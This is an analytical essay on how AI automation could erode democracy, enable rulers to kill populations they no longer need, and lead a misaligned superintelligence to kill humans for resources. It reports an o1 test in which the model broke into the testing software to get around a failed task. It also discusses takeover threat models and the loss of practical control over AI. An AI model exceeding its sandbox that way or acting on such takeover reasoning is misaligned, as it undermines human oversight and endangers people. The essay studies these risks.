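In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) studied 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least a decade. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Some of that may reflect a worldwide trend, but after 15 years their democracy scores had risen about 9 points more, on a 100-point scale, than the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, and protests for democracy became more common. Andersen and colleagues are cautious about saying that the decline caused the change, but a country's unchanging history or culture can't explain why its politics changed when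 oil production fell.

Others doubt there is a general rule. Smith and Waldner argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that any curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that oil may have helped stabilize new democracies elsewhere. Latin America's oil producers and Indonesia became democracies.

The evidence that oil destroys existing democracies is much weaker than the evidence that it props up autocracies. In *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti (2019) compared 12 countries with similar ones that had not had an oil shock, dating each shock from the peak in oil discoveries. Most became less democratic than the comparison suggested they would have been without the shock, but countries that were already highly democratic, such as India and Colombia, did not. Bergougui and Murshed (2020), who studied 100 developing countries,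 similarly found signs of an oil curse if they ignored earlier institutions that favoured democracy.

Norway is the best-known case. It was a full democracy long before it found oil, as VoxEU's *Norway's wealth not just oil* emphasises, and it had a capable civil service with little corruption. It put its oil income into a public fund now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person.

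If AI income works like oil income, people in established democracies have a good chance of keeping their rights, and people in dictatorships have less hope of gaining any. But Norway gets about 70% of its government revenue from sources other than oil, Norwegians still staff its army, courts and ministries, and even Saudi Arabia needs soldiers. No state has ever been able to do without its people altogether, so the oil evidence comes from a milder condition than the one Drago and Laine fear. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) treats the collapse of democratic institutions under AGI as a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but very serious. That seems reasonable for a country like Norway over the next few decades, but too optimistic for countries where courts and elections are already weak.

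### Would the owners and rulers be safe?

Some people who expect all this plan to get rich first, ideally by owning shares in an AI company. The blogger Fernando Borretti argues in a 2026 essay, *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, that the plan would fail. His premise is that human labour has become obsolete. The argument then goes in stages:

1. Companies replace their workers, who live on welfare or in odd corners of the economy where customers want a human.
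2. The owners no longer do anything useful either. They have no army, and their wealth consists of legal claims that the state enforces. In a war for survival, the state seizes their factories and the machines carry on working. Governments usually avoid this because people stop investing and working hard if they expect to lose the proceeds, but machines would not.
3. Human rulers become the slowest part of their own governments. They sleep, and they know far less than their AI systems. States that leave decisions to AI defeat those that don't, until the remaining leaders are ceremonial and pick from options that machines have prepared.

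Borretti is right in the second stage that shares are only as safe as the courts and police that protect them. But he moves too quickly from owners being unnecessary to owners losing everything. Societies support many people they don't strictly need, including Britain's royal family. Something has to push the owners out, and in this argument it is war. A long peace would remove most of that pressure, and nuclear weapons might let a state with slow human leaders survive among faster rivals.

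Borretti also asserts that the rich have little political power, and admits that one essay probably won't persuade readers who disagree. The claim is especially doubtful for the owners of AI companies. In the essay, generals and members of Congress replace the board of a weapons company, and the AI running the company keeps building missiles. But an AI aligned with its shareholders might help them resist. The outcome would depend on whose instructions the systems followed when the dispute began, and a company that controlled the government's AI might win.

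The argument is weakest on obedience. The seizure works because AI serves any new master without complaint, but Borretti later doubts that a superintelligence would be content to serve people at all, and compares its sense of duty to a compulsion that it would want cured. Both could be true if early systems were obedient and later ones were not. But then misaligned AI would cause the final loss of control, and that claim needs its own evidence. Borretti replies that people would be at the mercy of even perfectly aligned machines. That is true in terms of physical force, but a perfectly aligned machine would hand back control if people asked for it.

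The third stage is more plausible for fighting than for governing. A president can let a computer shoot down incoming missiles and still decide whether to make peace. This would be harder if the president relied on the same computer to find out who fired the missiles.

### Can people secure their position in time?

People who are less worried argue that workers, voters and soldiers have plenty of bargaining power now and can use it to write ownership and legal rights into law before they lose it. Kulveit and colleagues mention Beren Millidge's objection that England's landed aristocrats began the Industrial Revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This is a fair warning that people could lose influence, but it is less worrying for their welfare, since many of those families stayed rich for generations after they stopped running the country.

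Another reply is that institutions outlast the conditions that produced them. Drago and Laine accept that cultures and governments have a lot of inertia but think incentives outweigh it in the long run. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who argues that nearly all farming societies became hierarchical and that industry later favored states whose people were educated and fairly free. Such changes can take centuries, and Norway's democracy shows no sign of giving way after half a century of oil. Inertia probably protects people for a while, but AI could change a state's incentives much faster than farming did, so how much that protection helps depends on whether people use the time.

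AI could also work for ordinary people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates to represent a person's interests and keep up with the speed of automated business and government. A tenant could have an advocate that reads every planning proposal and objects to the bad ones, which today only a large landlord can afford. Delegates would help people a great deal with complexity but much less against force, because a delegate can argue with a government but can't make it obey. Whoever ran the delegate's computers could also alter it or switch it off.

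### Which remedies would still work?

Suppose a government 20 years from now wants to cancel whatever protections people have won, and its police, soldiers and civil servants are machines that follow its orders.

A guaranteed income would be affordable but easy to take away. In a country that produces $80,000 per person a year, paying everyone $20,000 costs a quarter of output. If output grew tenfold, the same payment would cost 2.5%. But the government could end it with a single decision, and a fixed sum might not buy enough food if land rents rose. *Position* (2026) urges governments to pass "token taxes" on AI before they lose the incentive to care for their citizens. An early tax would start raising money, but a later government could repeal it or keep the proceeds. Drago and Laine add that a country which taxed AI heavily to fund such payments could fall behind its rivals.

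Shared ownership is somewhat more secure. If every citizen held shares in companies across many countries, no single government could seize them all. A household that owned its land, solar panels and computers would be harder to dispossess than one that depended on welfare. But owners would still need somebody to enforce their rights, and machine police could make it easy to evict people one house at a time.

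*Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll's study of oil-rich Guyana, suggests that safeguards such as national wealth funds may result from politicians' willingness to spend wisely rather than cause it. Norway's fund is safe mainly because Norwegians can vote out a government that raids it. A similar fund would offer much less protection in a country where voters lacked that power.

Keeping people in key offices is the most promising of these remedies, because it changes who carries out the government's orders. If arresting protesters required the cooperation of thousands of human officers, many could refuse. But the people in these jobs need real control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that an organisation can keep its legal authority over an AI system and still be unable to exercise it, because it has no workable alternative to the system. A minister might have the legal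 right to switch off the system that runs the hospitals, but wouldn't dare to if nobody else knew how to run them. Keeping that right usable requires backup systems, staff who still have the skills, and regular practice in switching over.

Kulveit and colleagues see limits on AI mostly as stopgaps. The more a limit costs, the more tempting it is to get around, and countries without limits may become the most powerful. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

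How much a country would lose by requiring humans depends heavily on the job, however. A country that required human approval for every shot in its missile defences might lose a war. One that required human police, judges and election officials, and human soldiers for any operation against its own citizens, would spend more and act more slowly but could defend itself almost as well. It could therefore keep such a rule more easily under pressure from rivals. People would have to adopt the rule while the police and army are still human, because afterwards they could no longer threaten a government that refused to give up power.

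## Would rulers kill people they no longer need?

According to two arguments published online, a government with machine police and soldiers would have reasons to kill its people, even though it could ignore them and let them live. In both arguments, the machines do what their owners want, so the AI is not misaligned.

### Why mass killing has needed helpers

*Populectomy.ai* is an essay named after its own word for the violent removal of most of a population. It offers an explanation of why people can live together in such large numbers, and predicts that AI will take away the reason. In outline:

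1. Killing a great many people takes many willing helpers.
2. The helpers want to survive too, so cooperating with rivals is usually a better bet than trying to eliminate them.
3. AI and robots will let a group eliminate its rivals without human allies.
4. Once that is possible, some group will do it, and civilisation on a mass scale will end.

This is mass killing but not extinction, because the killers are human and survive. The essay also claims that a very small population with carefully chosen technologies would be a better future, ideally reached without violence. It advises resisting AI development. In *USD500 bounty for engagement on asymmetric AI risk*, a discussion of a small group using AI to kill everyone else, one reader groups the scenario with permanent dictatorship, as an abuse of power by humans.

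Past genocides took many people to carry out. In 1994, hundreds of thousands of Rwandans took part in killing about 800,000 others. But willing helpers have seldom been hard to find. In July 1942, a German police commander told about 500 men they could stay out of a massacre of Polish Jews, and only about a dozen did so at first. Mass killing also doesn't always require many people. For decades, a few leaders and the crews who obey them have been able to kill tens of millions with nuclear weapons, though these are little use to a ruler who wants to clear a population and keep its land.

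Soldiers' refusals have mostly protected crowds of their fellow citizens. In Manila in 1986, troops would not attack civilians shielding mutinous officers, and President Ferdinand Marcos fled the country. In Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Refusal does not always prevent killing. In May 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The government replaced him and found units that would obey, and those units killed at least hundreds of people.

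Soldiers' refusals to kill have done much less to prevent genocide, where the killers usually see the victims as a different people and a threat. A ruler who turned on most of the population would be closer to Marcos's position, because the victims would include the soldiers' own families. Replacing soldiers with robots would therefore remove the safeguard of refusal in the kind of case where it has worked best.

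The difficulty of killing is only one reason people cooperate. They also leave their rivals alive because they trade with them, marry them or think that killing them is wrong. Full automation would end much of the trade but would not remove the other reasons.

The prediction that someone would use the ability is the least supported part of the argument. A ruler might attack out of fear that someone else will do it first. The United States faced a mild version of this situation from 1945 to 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons and expected the Soviet Union to build them. It did not attack, but it had few bombs at the time, so this is only weak evidence of restraint.

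If the essay's reasoning is right, the killers would also be in danger. Suppose a hundred people control the robots and kill everyone else. Any ten of them who gained control could then kill the other ninety, again without needing allies. All hundred can see this in advance, so anyone invited to join has a good reason to expose the plan. This deterrent is weaker if one person alone controls the robots from the start.

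### How much killing machines can do without people in 2026

The United Nations defines autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Activists say that autonomous armed drones have already struck targets in a few conflicts, but no army has deployed them widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Armies much more commonly use AI that is less independent. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) calls the military adoption of AI a global phenomenon. Much of this AI sorts information or suggests targets, and a person still decides whether to fire.

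A weapon that chooses its own target replaces the soldier who would otherwise shoot, but technicians still have to charge and repair it, drivers have to deliver it, and miners and factory workers have to supply its parts. Some of these people would have little chance to refuse, since a ruler could stockpile the weapons before anyone knew what they were for. But the technicians who kept the weapons running during the killing could still refuse.

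Even partial automation could greatly weaken the safeguard. Suppose each person who knows about a plan has a 1% chance of exposing it, regardless of what the others do. The chance that the plan stays secret is about 1 in 23,000 if 1,000 people know, but 82% if only 20 do. Real conspirators influence one another, so these figures are only an illustration. A ruler could also choose 20 people for their loyalty, pay them well and watch them closely, which is much harder with an army.

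No state in December 2026 could carry out the scenario in *Populectomy.ai*, because armies still depend on very large numbers of people. The useful warning sign would be a fall in the number of people a government needs in order to use force inside its own borders. That number could become dangerously small well before machines do every job.

### When killing has paid

In *Strategic Mass Killings*, the economists Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015) try to explain why some conflicts end in mass killing and others don't. They model groups that compete for a country's income, which comes partly from labour and partly from resource rents such as oil money. Killing members of a rival group removes their claim on the rents, but it also destroys their labour.

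A simplified example shows how the two effects compete. Suppose a country of ten million people has a ruling group of six million and a minority of four million. Oil brings in $40 billion a year, and political constraints force the rulers to share it equally, at $4,000 per person. The minority receives $16 billion of this, which the ruling group could keep if the minority were gone.

Suppose the ruling group also gains $5,000 a year from the work of each member of the minority, through taxes and trade. By killing the minority, the rulers would gain $16 billion but lose $20 billion. If each person's work were worth only $1,000 to the rulers, they would lose $4 billion and come out $12 billion ahead, before counting the cost of the violence.

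The model predicts that mass killing is most likely where resource rents are high, labour is unproductive, institutions constrain how the rents are shared, and society is polarised between rival groups. Esteban and colleagues tested it across countries and across ethnic groups, and the results confirmed the role of oil, gas, diamonds and the other main factors.

Between 1960 and 2000, mass killing occurred in 50 of 152 civil wars but in none of 23 interstate wars. If interstate wars had carried the same risk, about one in three, the chance of seeing no cases in 23 would have been around 1 in 10,000. The 2010 version of *Strategic Mass Killings* attributes the difference to group sizes mattering less for future rents in a war between states. A defeated foreign country usually has no claim on the winner's oil income, so the winner gains less by reducing that country's population.

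The dates leave out the Second World War, in which Germany murdered about six million Jews, most of them in countries it had invaded. Greed explains some mass killings much better than others. The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of roughly a fifth of Cambodia's people between 1975 and 1979, although the country had no oil wealth and depended on its people's labour. A leader with a strong enough ideology may kill even when doing so greatly harms the state.

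### What if labour were worth nothing?

In the oil example, full automation would reduce the value of the minority's work to zero, and the ruling group would gain the full $16 billion by killing them. If the model is right, obsolescence would remove an important restraint on killing. It is less clear how far the historical evidence applies, because countries with low productivity have usually been poor and had weak governments. There has never been a rich country where machines had made labour worthless.

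The Gulf monarchies may be the closest comparison, since they live largely on oil and depend little on their citizens' work. They have generally used their oil income to pay those citizens generous benefits. Oil income also funded Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq, which killed at least 50,000 Kurds in 1988.

Rulers whom nobody could overthrow might have less reason to kill. In the model, rulers gain from killing the minority because they would otherwise have to share the $40 billion with it. If they could keep all the money anyway, killing the minority would save them only what they had chosen to spend on it. Completely secure rulers would also have no revolt to fear.

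Rulers would still have some motives to kill. They might want land that other people occupy, hate a particular group or believe that a smaller population would be better for the planet. They might also feel insecure long after they had any reason to. Stalin had hundreds of thousands of people shot in 1937 and 1938, when no organised rival was close to overthrowing him. But these motives vary from one ruler to another, so they don't support the claim that killing would become the normal policy.

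The years before rulers become secure look more dangerous. A government might already have enough machines to kill a large part of its population, and it would have a motive to do so while courts, elections or armed opponents could still force it to share the income.

This creates a problem for plans to pay every citizen an equal share of the income from machines. Equal shares would protect people from poverty, but each death would leave more for everyone else. That incentive would hardly matter in a country like Norway, but it could matter a great deal in a country already divided between hostile groups. The payments would be much safer there if none of those groups controlled the police.

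### Would states have to kill to compete?

A ruler who doesn't want to kill anyone might still feel forced to by other countries. *Doom argument without ASI or misalignment* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) makes this case from seven premises, some stronger than others.

| Premise | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| 1. A country's power comes from military strength and trade | Largely, though allies and geography also matter |
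| 2. Military strength and trade require labour and resources | Yes, and machines could supply the labour |
| 3. Killing its own people leaves a country with less labour | Yes, for as long as people do useful work |
| 4. Most capital and supply chains serve people's needs | Yes today, but the share could shrink if a machine economy grew quickly |
| 5. AI will automate most human labour | Plausible, but a state that still needed a tenth of its workers would have to keep them and probably their families |
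| 6. A state can redirect the resources that sustain people to weapons, industry and exports | Partly, since electricity and steel have many uses but a cinema is not much help in making missiles |
| 7. Countries compete, and an advantage of many times over lets one overrun the rest | Doubtful when the weaker country has nuclear weapons |

The argument from these premises is that until now, a state that killed its own people made itself weaker, but after automation it could become many times stronger by putting everything they used to consume into weapons and factories. If one state did this, the others would have to copy it or lose to it. A coalition would be unlikely to stop it in advance, because that would mean attacking a nuclear power based on a forecast. Most of humanity would die as a result, even if no state acted out of hatred.

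The argument doesn't show why a state that wants to redirect resources would kill people. Pressure from rivals would give it a strong reason to spend little on its people, but it would need some further reason to kill them, because a government can cut consumption by taxing or rationing. During the Second World War, the United States put about two-fifths of its output into the war without starving its population.

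The size of the gain depends on how much people consume and how large the economy is. In this table, output starts at 100 units, of which people consume 60. All the figures are assumptions.

| Situation | Output | People consume | Left over for the state | Available without people | Gain for the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth yet, machines can do everything | 100 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 2.5 times as much |
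| No growth yet, half of output still depends on people | 100 | 60 | 40 | 50 | 25% |
| Tenfold growth, consumption unchanged | 1,000 | 60 | 940 | 1,000 | 6% |
| Tenfold growth, consumption doubles | 1,000 | 120 | 880 | 1,000 | 14% |
| Tenfold growth, consumption grows tenfold | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 2.5 times as much |

Killing people would give a government the "many times over" advantage only if they consumed a large part of what the economy produces. Even then, rationing would achieve most of it. If people had become ten times richer, a government could cut them back to their original 60 units and keep 940, compared with 1,000 if it killed them all. With no growth, a harsh ration of 15 units would leave the government 85, more than double its original 40.

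A gain of 6% would be small compared with the effects of growth. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, growth eventually reaches 18% a year, and at that rate a country would make up a 6% disadvantage in less than five months. If both countries reinvested everything that people didn't consume, their surpluses would grow at the same rate, so the 6% gap would not widen. The disruption, resistance and retaliation caused by killing a whole population would probably outweigh a 6% gain.

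Scarce land could change this result. If competition for farmland and energy made keeping people alive five times as expensive, it would take 300 of the 1,000 units, and a state without those people would have 43% more to spend. A government could reduce that cost by rationing land as well as goods, for instance by growing food more intensively. The competition argument is therefore much more worrying if land is scarce than if machines make everything cheap.

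A state's gain from killing its population is greatest before the economy has grown, but that is also when it is most likely to need its workers. If removing the population cut output from 100 to 40, the state would have the same surplus as before.

### Inertia, conscience and nuclear weapons

A reply to *Doom argument without ASI or misalignment* says that inertia alone makes it unlikely that states would kill their populations to reclaim resources. Governments have ministries, laws and budgets devoted to feeding and treating people, and someone would have to dismantle them. The reply also accepts that resources spent on welfare can't go into autonomous weapons and supercomputers. Inertia is therefore more likely to prevent a sudden massacre than a gradual reduction in benefits.

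The reply in the original argument is that joblessness would, for the first time, make killing people benefit rulers instead of harming them, and that this incentive would start a race. That would be a good reply if the benefit were large, but states often pass up small advantages, even in dangerous times. For example, few countries conscript everyone who could fight or make their citizens work as hard as is physically possible.

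Moral restraint should also matter a lot. Most people, including most politicians, would find the policy unthinkable, and so would their families and colleagues. Decent governments could refuse and still be able to defend themselves if killing gave only a small advantage, but if the advantage were decisive, one ruthless state could put pressure on all the rest. In the scenario from *Populectomy.ai*, where a single group could eliminate everyone else, every group able to do so would have to hold back.

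Nuclear weapons make it harder for a stronger country to overrun a weaker one. The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but attacking North Korea would still be very dangerous. According to the same reply, drones beat guns in a battle but are not better strategic weapons than nuclear bombs. A country that kept feeding its people could have fewer drones than its rivals and still deter an invasion.

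Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the others would need a reliable ally or a bomb of their own. The resulting spread of nuclear weapons could itself lead to mass death. Better missile defences or ways of finding submarines might also make a first strike more tempting. According to the original argument, the first states to kill their people would probably be nuclear powers. That would make it hard for outsiders to rescue those people, but it does not show that other nuclear powers would have to kill their own people too.

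### Neglect, war and falling births

Very large numbers of people could die without anyone deciding to kill them. The defender of the competition argument expects governments to redirect land, food and water to exports and other uses, causing most people to lose their homes and starve. Governments would use drones only if people resisted. This would start as neglect, but it could become mass killing if governments continued after the deaths became obvious.

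Rich states have let people die through neglect. About a million people died in the Irish famine that began in 1845, while merchants kept exporting Irish grain. Ireland was then part of the United Kingdom, the leading industrial power, but the victims had little money or influence in London. Those conditions could return on a larger scale if people lost their wages and political power.

But supporting people would also get cheaper relative to world output. Feeding eight billion people at $3 a day each would cost about $9 trillion a year, less than a tenth of today's output. After tenfold growth, the same food would cost less than a hundredth of output, unless land prices drove up its cost. Mass starvation would then require either very scarce land or rulers unwilling to give up 1% of what they had.

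War and low birth rates together could also shrink the population. The critic of p(doom) who considers this the most likely disaster compares people with American horses. About 1.3 million American horses and mules went to the First World War, mostly for foreign governments, before cars and tractors had finished replacing them. This raised the price of horses and made cars look like better value. Wars could similarly kill young people in countries that already have few births, while machines become cheaper than new workers and soldiers. Governments would then stop treating the shortage of births as an emergency.

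By the critic's figures, women average 1.41 children in Russia, 0.98 in Ukraine and 0.72 in South Korea. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself without immigration. At South Korea's rate, each generation is about a third the size of the one before.

The claim about war losses is the weaker half of this argument. If a drone fights better than a soldier and costs less, a general has little reason to send the soldier. Casualties would be worst while machines were lethal but armies still needed people to hold ground, roughly the situation in Ukraine. After that, civilians would be at greater risk than soldiers.

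Low birth rates could shrink the population enormously, but only slowly. If women everywhere had one child on average, the population would roughly halve every generation. Starting from eight billion, it would take more than 600 years to fall below a thousand people. Some communities have many more children than others and would make up a growing share of the population, so the average birth rate might well recover. If the US population fell by three-quarters, as horse numbers did, it would drop from about 340 million to its 1906 level. Many countries would struggle with such a decline, but they would have plenty of time to respond.

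### What limits on autonomous weapons would change

Most governments say they want rules on autonomous weapons. In November 2025, a UN General Assembly committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution calling for work on the elements of an agreement (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). The resolution warned of an arms race and of the weapons spreading to non-state groups.

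The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate binding rules. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the weapons.

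Løvold (2026), who writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the draft text shrank during the final night. Around 2 a.m., it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

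The member states agreed to spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text and decide afterwards whether it would be binding. The Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the failure to start negotiations and renewed its call for binding rules.

A treaty could help even though a ruler willing to commit mass murder would also be willing to break it. It could discourage companies from mass-producing the weapons, give officers a legal reason to refuse to deploy them, and make a secret build-up a violation that other countries could act on early. These benefits depend on enough of the major military powers joining.

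But an agreement limited to armed conflict could leave a government free to use autonomous weapons against its own people, including protesters. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch expects police forces to use these weapons too, and notes that human rights law applies in peacetime as well as in war. According to Common Dreams, the group considers such weapons incompatible with the right to peaceful assembly, partly because nobody could program or train them for every situation. Preventing governments from using them on their own people would probably take national laws on policing as well as a treaty.

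The Red Cross wants "meaningful human control" over the use of force. If a treaty allowed that to mean one officer approving the actions of 10,000 drones, the officer might prevent some mistakes, but a ruler would need only one obedient person. Protection against mass killing requires many people with a real chance to refuse, so the treaty would have to limit how many weapons one person can control.

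A rule that humans must make the final decision to attack would be hard to check. A drone that needs a pilot might need only new software to fly and choose targets by itself, and the two versions could look identical to an inspector. Inspectors could count drones and factories much more easily than they could examine every program, so a cap on stockpiles may be more practical.

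## Would an AI outside human control kill us for resources?

A misaligned AI might kill people without having any attitude towards them, as a builder who drains a pond kills the frogs. A ruler who kills people to keep their share of the oil money has a motive that concerns them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest campaigners on the dangers of superintelligence, wrote that the AI would feel neither hatred nor love for people, but that they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

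The remark is about what an AI would do after a takeover, not whether it could take over or then reach every person.

### The argument from indifference

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out the reasoning in an essay called *But why would the AI kill us?* In outline:

1. The AI has aims that it could pursue better with more energy, matter or space.
2. It places no value on people being alive.
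3. People and their surroundings contain resources that are worth more to the AI than the trouble of collecting them.
4. The AI therefore collects them, and people die.

A common objection is that the solar system is enormous, so the AI could mine asteroids instead. Soares answers that it could mine asteroids and take Earth's resources too, just as someone emptying a house takes the furniture and also the coins behind the sofa, because they are still worth something. This is a good answer if the AI has no reason to hold back, so a lot depends on the second step, which Soares says the essay doesn't argue for.

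The first step also needs support, since an AI content with one power station would leave almost everything to us. Yudkowsky replies that AI companies would treat such a system as a failure and build a more ambitious one. He points to a hacking test OpenAI gave its o1 model in 2024. The program o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a way into the software running the test, launched a new copy of the program and made it print the answer.

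That persistence is impressive, but a system can persist at a task without seeking unlimited resources. A chess program, for example, tries to win every game but has no use for a second board. Yudkowsky's point about companies is more convincing, because one ambitious system would be enough to cause the problem unless people or other AIs restrained it.

### Materials, threats and side effects

An indifferent AI could have several reasons to kill people, and they differ a great deal in strength.

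The weakest resource-based reason for an AI to kill people is to use the materials in their bodies. By a rough estimate, the bodies of all eight billion people contain as much chemical energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in half a minute. All the living matter on the planet, most of it plants, contains perhaps a day or two's worth. Soares suggests that burning the biosphere could still speed up an AI's plans a little. It could, but even a very slight reason to keep people alive would outweigh such a small gain.

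Killing people to remove a threat makes more sense than killing them for resources. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. Soares argues that killing everyone would be easier than watching everyone forever, especially since some people would try to evade the watchers. One reply to the essay is that a superintelligence could assign several AI guards to every person using a trivial share of its resources. It could also take away the chip factories and data centres, which people would need to build a rival and would find hard to replace in secret.

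This motive depends on how strong the AI is. An AI that still needs people to repair its power lines would harm itself by killing them all, and one that is vastly more powerful than humanity has little to fear from people. The dangerous period is in between, when robots can keep the hardware running but people could still do the AI real damage. A weak AI might also kill large numbers of people to carry out a threat or win a war, as a human government might.

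An AI could kill people without wanting their atoms or fearing them. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that people tend to "die as a side effect" when an AI that doesn't care about them uses the world's resources. He gives the example of a Dyson sphere, a vast shell of solar collectors around the Sun. If it captured all the sunlight, the Earth would freeze.

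Heat is a more immediate danger. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, tells a story about an escaped AI in which, according to The Spectator's review, tiny fusion generators copy themselves every hour until the oceans boil. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who replied to Soares's essay, also thinks that industry wrecking the climate is more plausible and more important than a Dyson sphere freezing the planet.

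### What it would cost to spare the Earth

The Sun shines in all directions, and the Earth is a small target. Seen from the Sun, it is a disc with an area of πR², where R is the Earth's radius of 6,371 km. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, d, which is about 150 million km, sunlight is spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². The Earth's share is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

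or about one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that collected all the Sun's light except the part that reaches the Earth would give up less than a billionth of its income. For someone with a fortune of a billion dollars, the equivalent loss would be 45 cents.

Keeping people alive without the rest of the planet would take even less energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 billion watts of food energy. Growing the food under lamps might take a hundred times as much power, which would still be less than a trillionth of the Sun's output.

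But even if preserving humans took only a tiny share of an AI's resources, the AI might not choose to do it. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that you could easily keep a pile of forty-one stones in your house, but you almost certainly don't. Yudkowsky has also compared the Earth's share of the Sun's light to $77 out of the $170 billion then owned by the French businessman Bernard Arnault, who won't send you $77 just because he can afford it. Critics of the comparison noted that Arnault does give to charity. But he chooses the causes, so the comparison still counters the argument that an AI would spare us simply because the solar system is so large.

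The supplement adds a point that matters more in practice: the AI will start out on Earth. The Earth's sunlight is a billionth of what the AI could collect once it has spread around the Sun, but at first the Earth's mines, power stations and factories are all it has. Sparing people could therefore take a large share of its resources at first, even though it would take almost none in the long run.

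### How industry could overheat the planet

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, work out what would happen to a planet whose inhabitants kept using more of it. The Earth stays at a steady temperature when it loses as much energy to space as it takes in. The energy it gives off rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the temperature rises with the fourth root of the energy coming in:

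T = T₀ × (1 + Q/F)^(1/4)

Here T₀ is the present average temperature of about 288 kelvin (15°C), Q is the heat from machines and F is the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. Sunlight arrives at 1,360 watts per square metre. Averaging over the globe divides this by four, and the Earth reflects about 30% of it, which leaves F at about 238 watts per square metre.

If machines released as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, Q/F would be 1 and the average temperature would be 288 × 2^(1/4), or about 342.5 kelvin. That is nearly 70°C, a rise of about 55°C.

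Human energy use today releases about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre. Reaching 238 would take a nearly 6,000-fold increase, which is only about 12.5 doublings. The table shows the results of the same formula for the levels of warming that Balbi and Lingam treat as dangerous.

| Average warming | What could happen | Energy use compared with today | Doublings | Years at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
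| 6°C | Collapse of biodiversity | 510 times | 9 | 315 |
| 12°C | Heat makes large areas uninhabitable for people and most other mammals | 1,050 times | 10 | 350 |
| 42°C | The planet starts to lose its water | 4,300 times | 12 | 420 |
| 55°C | Machine heat equals absorbed sunlight | 5,950 times | 12.5 | 440 |

Energy use has grown by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution, and at that rate the heat this releases won't be a problem for centuries. Energy use might grow much faster if robots could build more robots and power plants. If it doubled every year, the Earth would be 12°C warmer in ten years. If generators doubled every hour, as in the book, energy use would reach that level in ten hours, though the oceans would take much longer to warm up.

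Balbi and Lingam expect the simple formula to understate the warming, because it leaves out changes in the atmosphere, such as extra water vapour, that would trap more heat. It also leaves out where the energy would come from. Ordinary solar panels add much less heat than a reactor, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. By the same formula, covering the whole planet with perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27°C, and would leave no land for fields. To reach 55°C, the AI would need something like nuclear fusion on a huge scale, or sunlight redirected from space.

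An AI that wanted to avoid all this could use about 80 times as much energy as people do now and warm the planet by only 1°C. That should be enough to build factories in space, where waste heat doesn't warm the Earth. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth liveable would delay an AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year. The AI would lose some resources by waiting, because the universe is expanding and the most distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach. But Christiano puts the total gain from killing everyone at between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's eventual resources.

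### Would very slight concern be enough?

If sparing people takes a billionth of the AI's resources, an AI that cared about them even a billionth as much as about everything else might spare them. Christiano therefore thinks the argument should be about whether AI would care about people even slightly, and that *But why would the AI kill us?* largely skips that question.

The main evidence that an AI might care enough to spare us comes from humans, who care about powerless strangers even though nobody designed them to. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and people spend far more than that on protecting wild animals, honouring gods that most people don't believe in, and many other causes. Christiano expects minds with messy, complicated preferences to end up with some concern of this kind. AI systems also learn from huge amounts of human writing in which kindness is common,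 and companies train them to be pleasant to people.

Soares's first reply is that getting an AI to care even slightly about people, in a way that would survive its becoming far more intelligent, is almost as hard as solving alignment entirely. Human kindness came from a particular evolutionary history that AI doesn't share. Good behaviour in today's systems is little evidence either way, because an AI that cares about people would behave helpfully in training, but so would one with some other aim that happens to make it helpful there. Soares compares this with the human taste for sugar, which helped our ancestors eat well but now leads us to eat biscuits.

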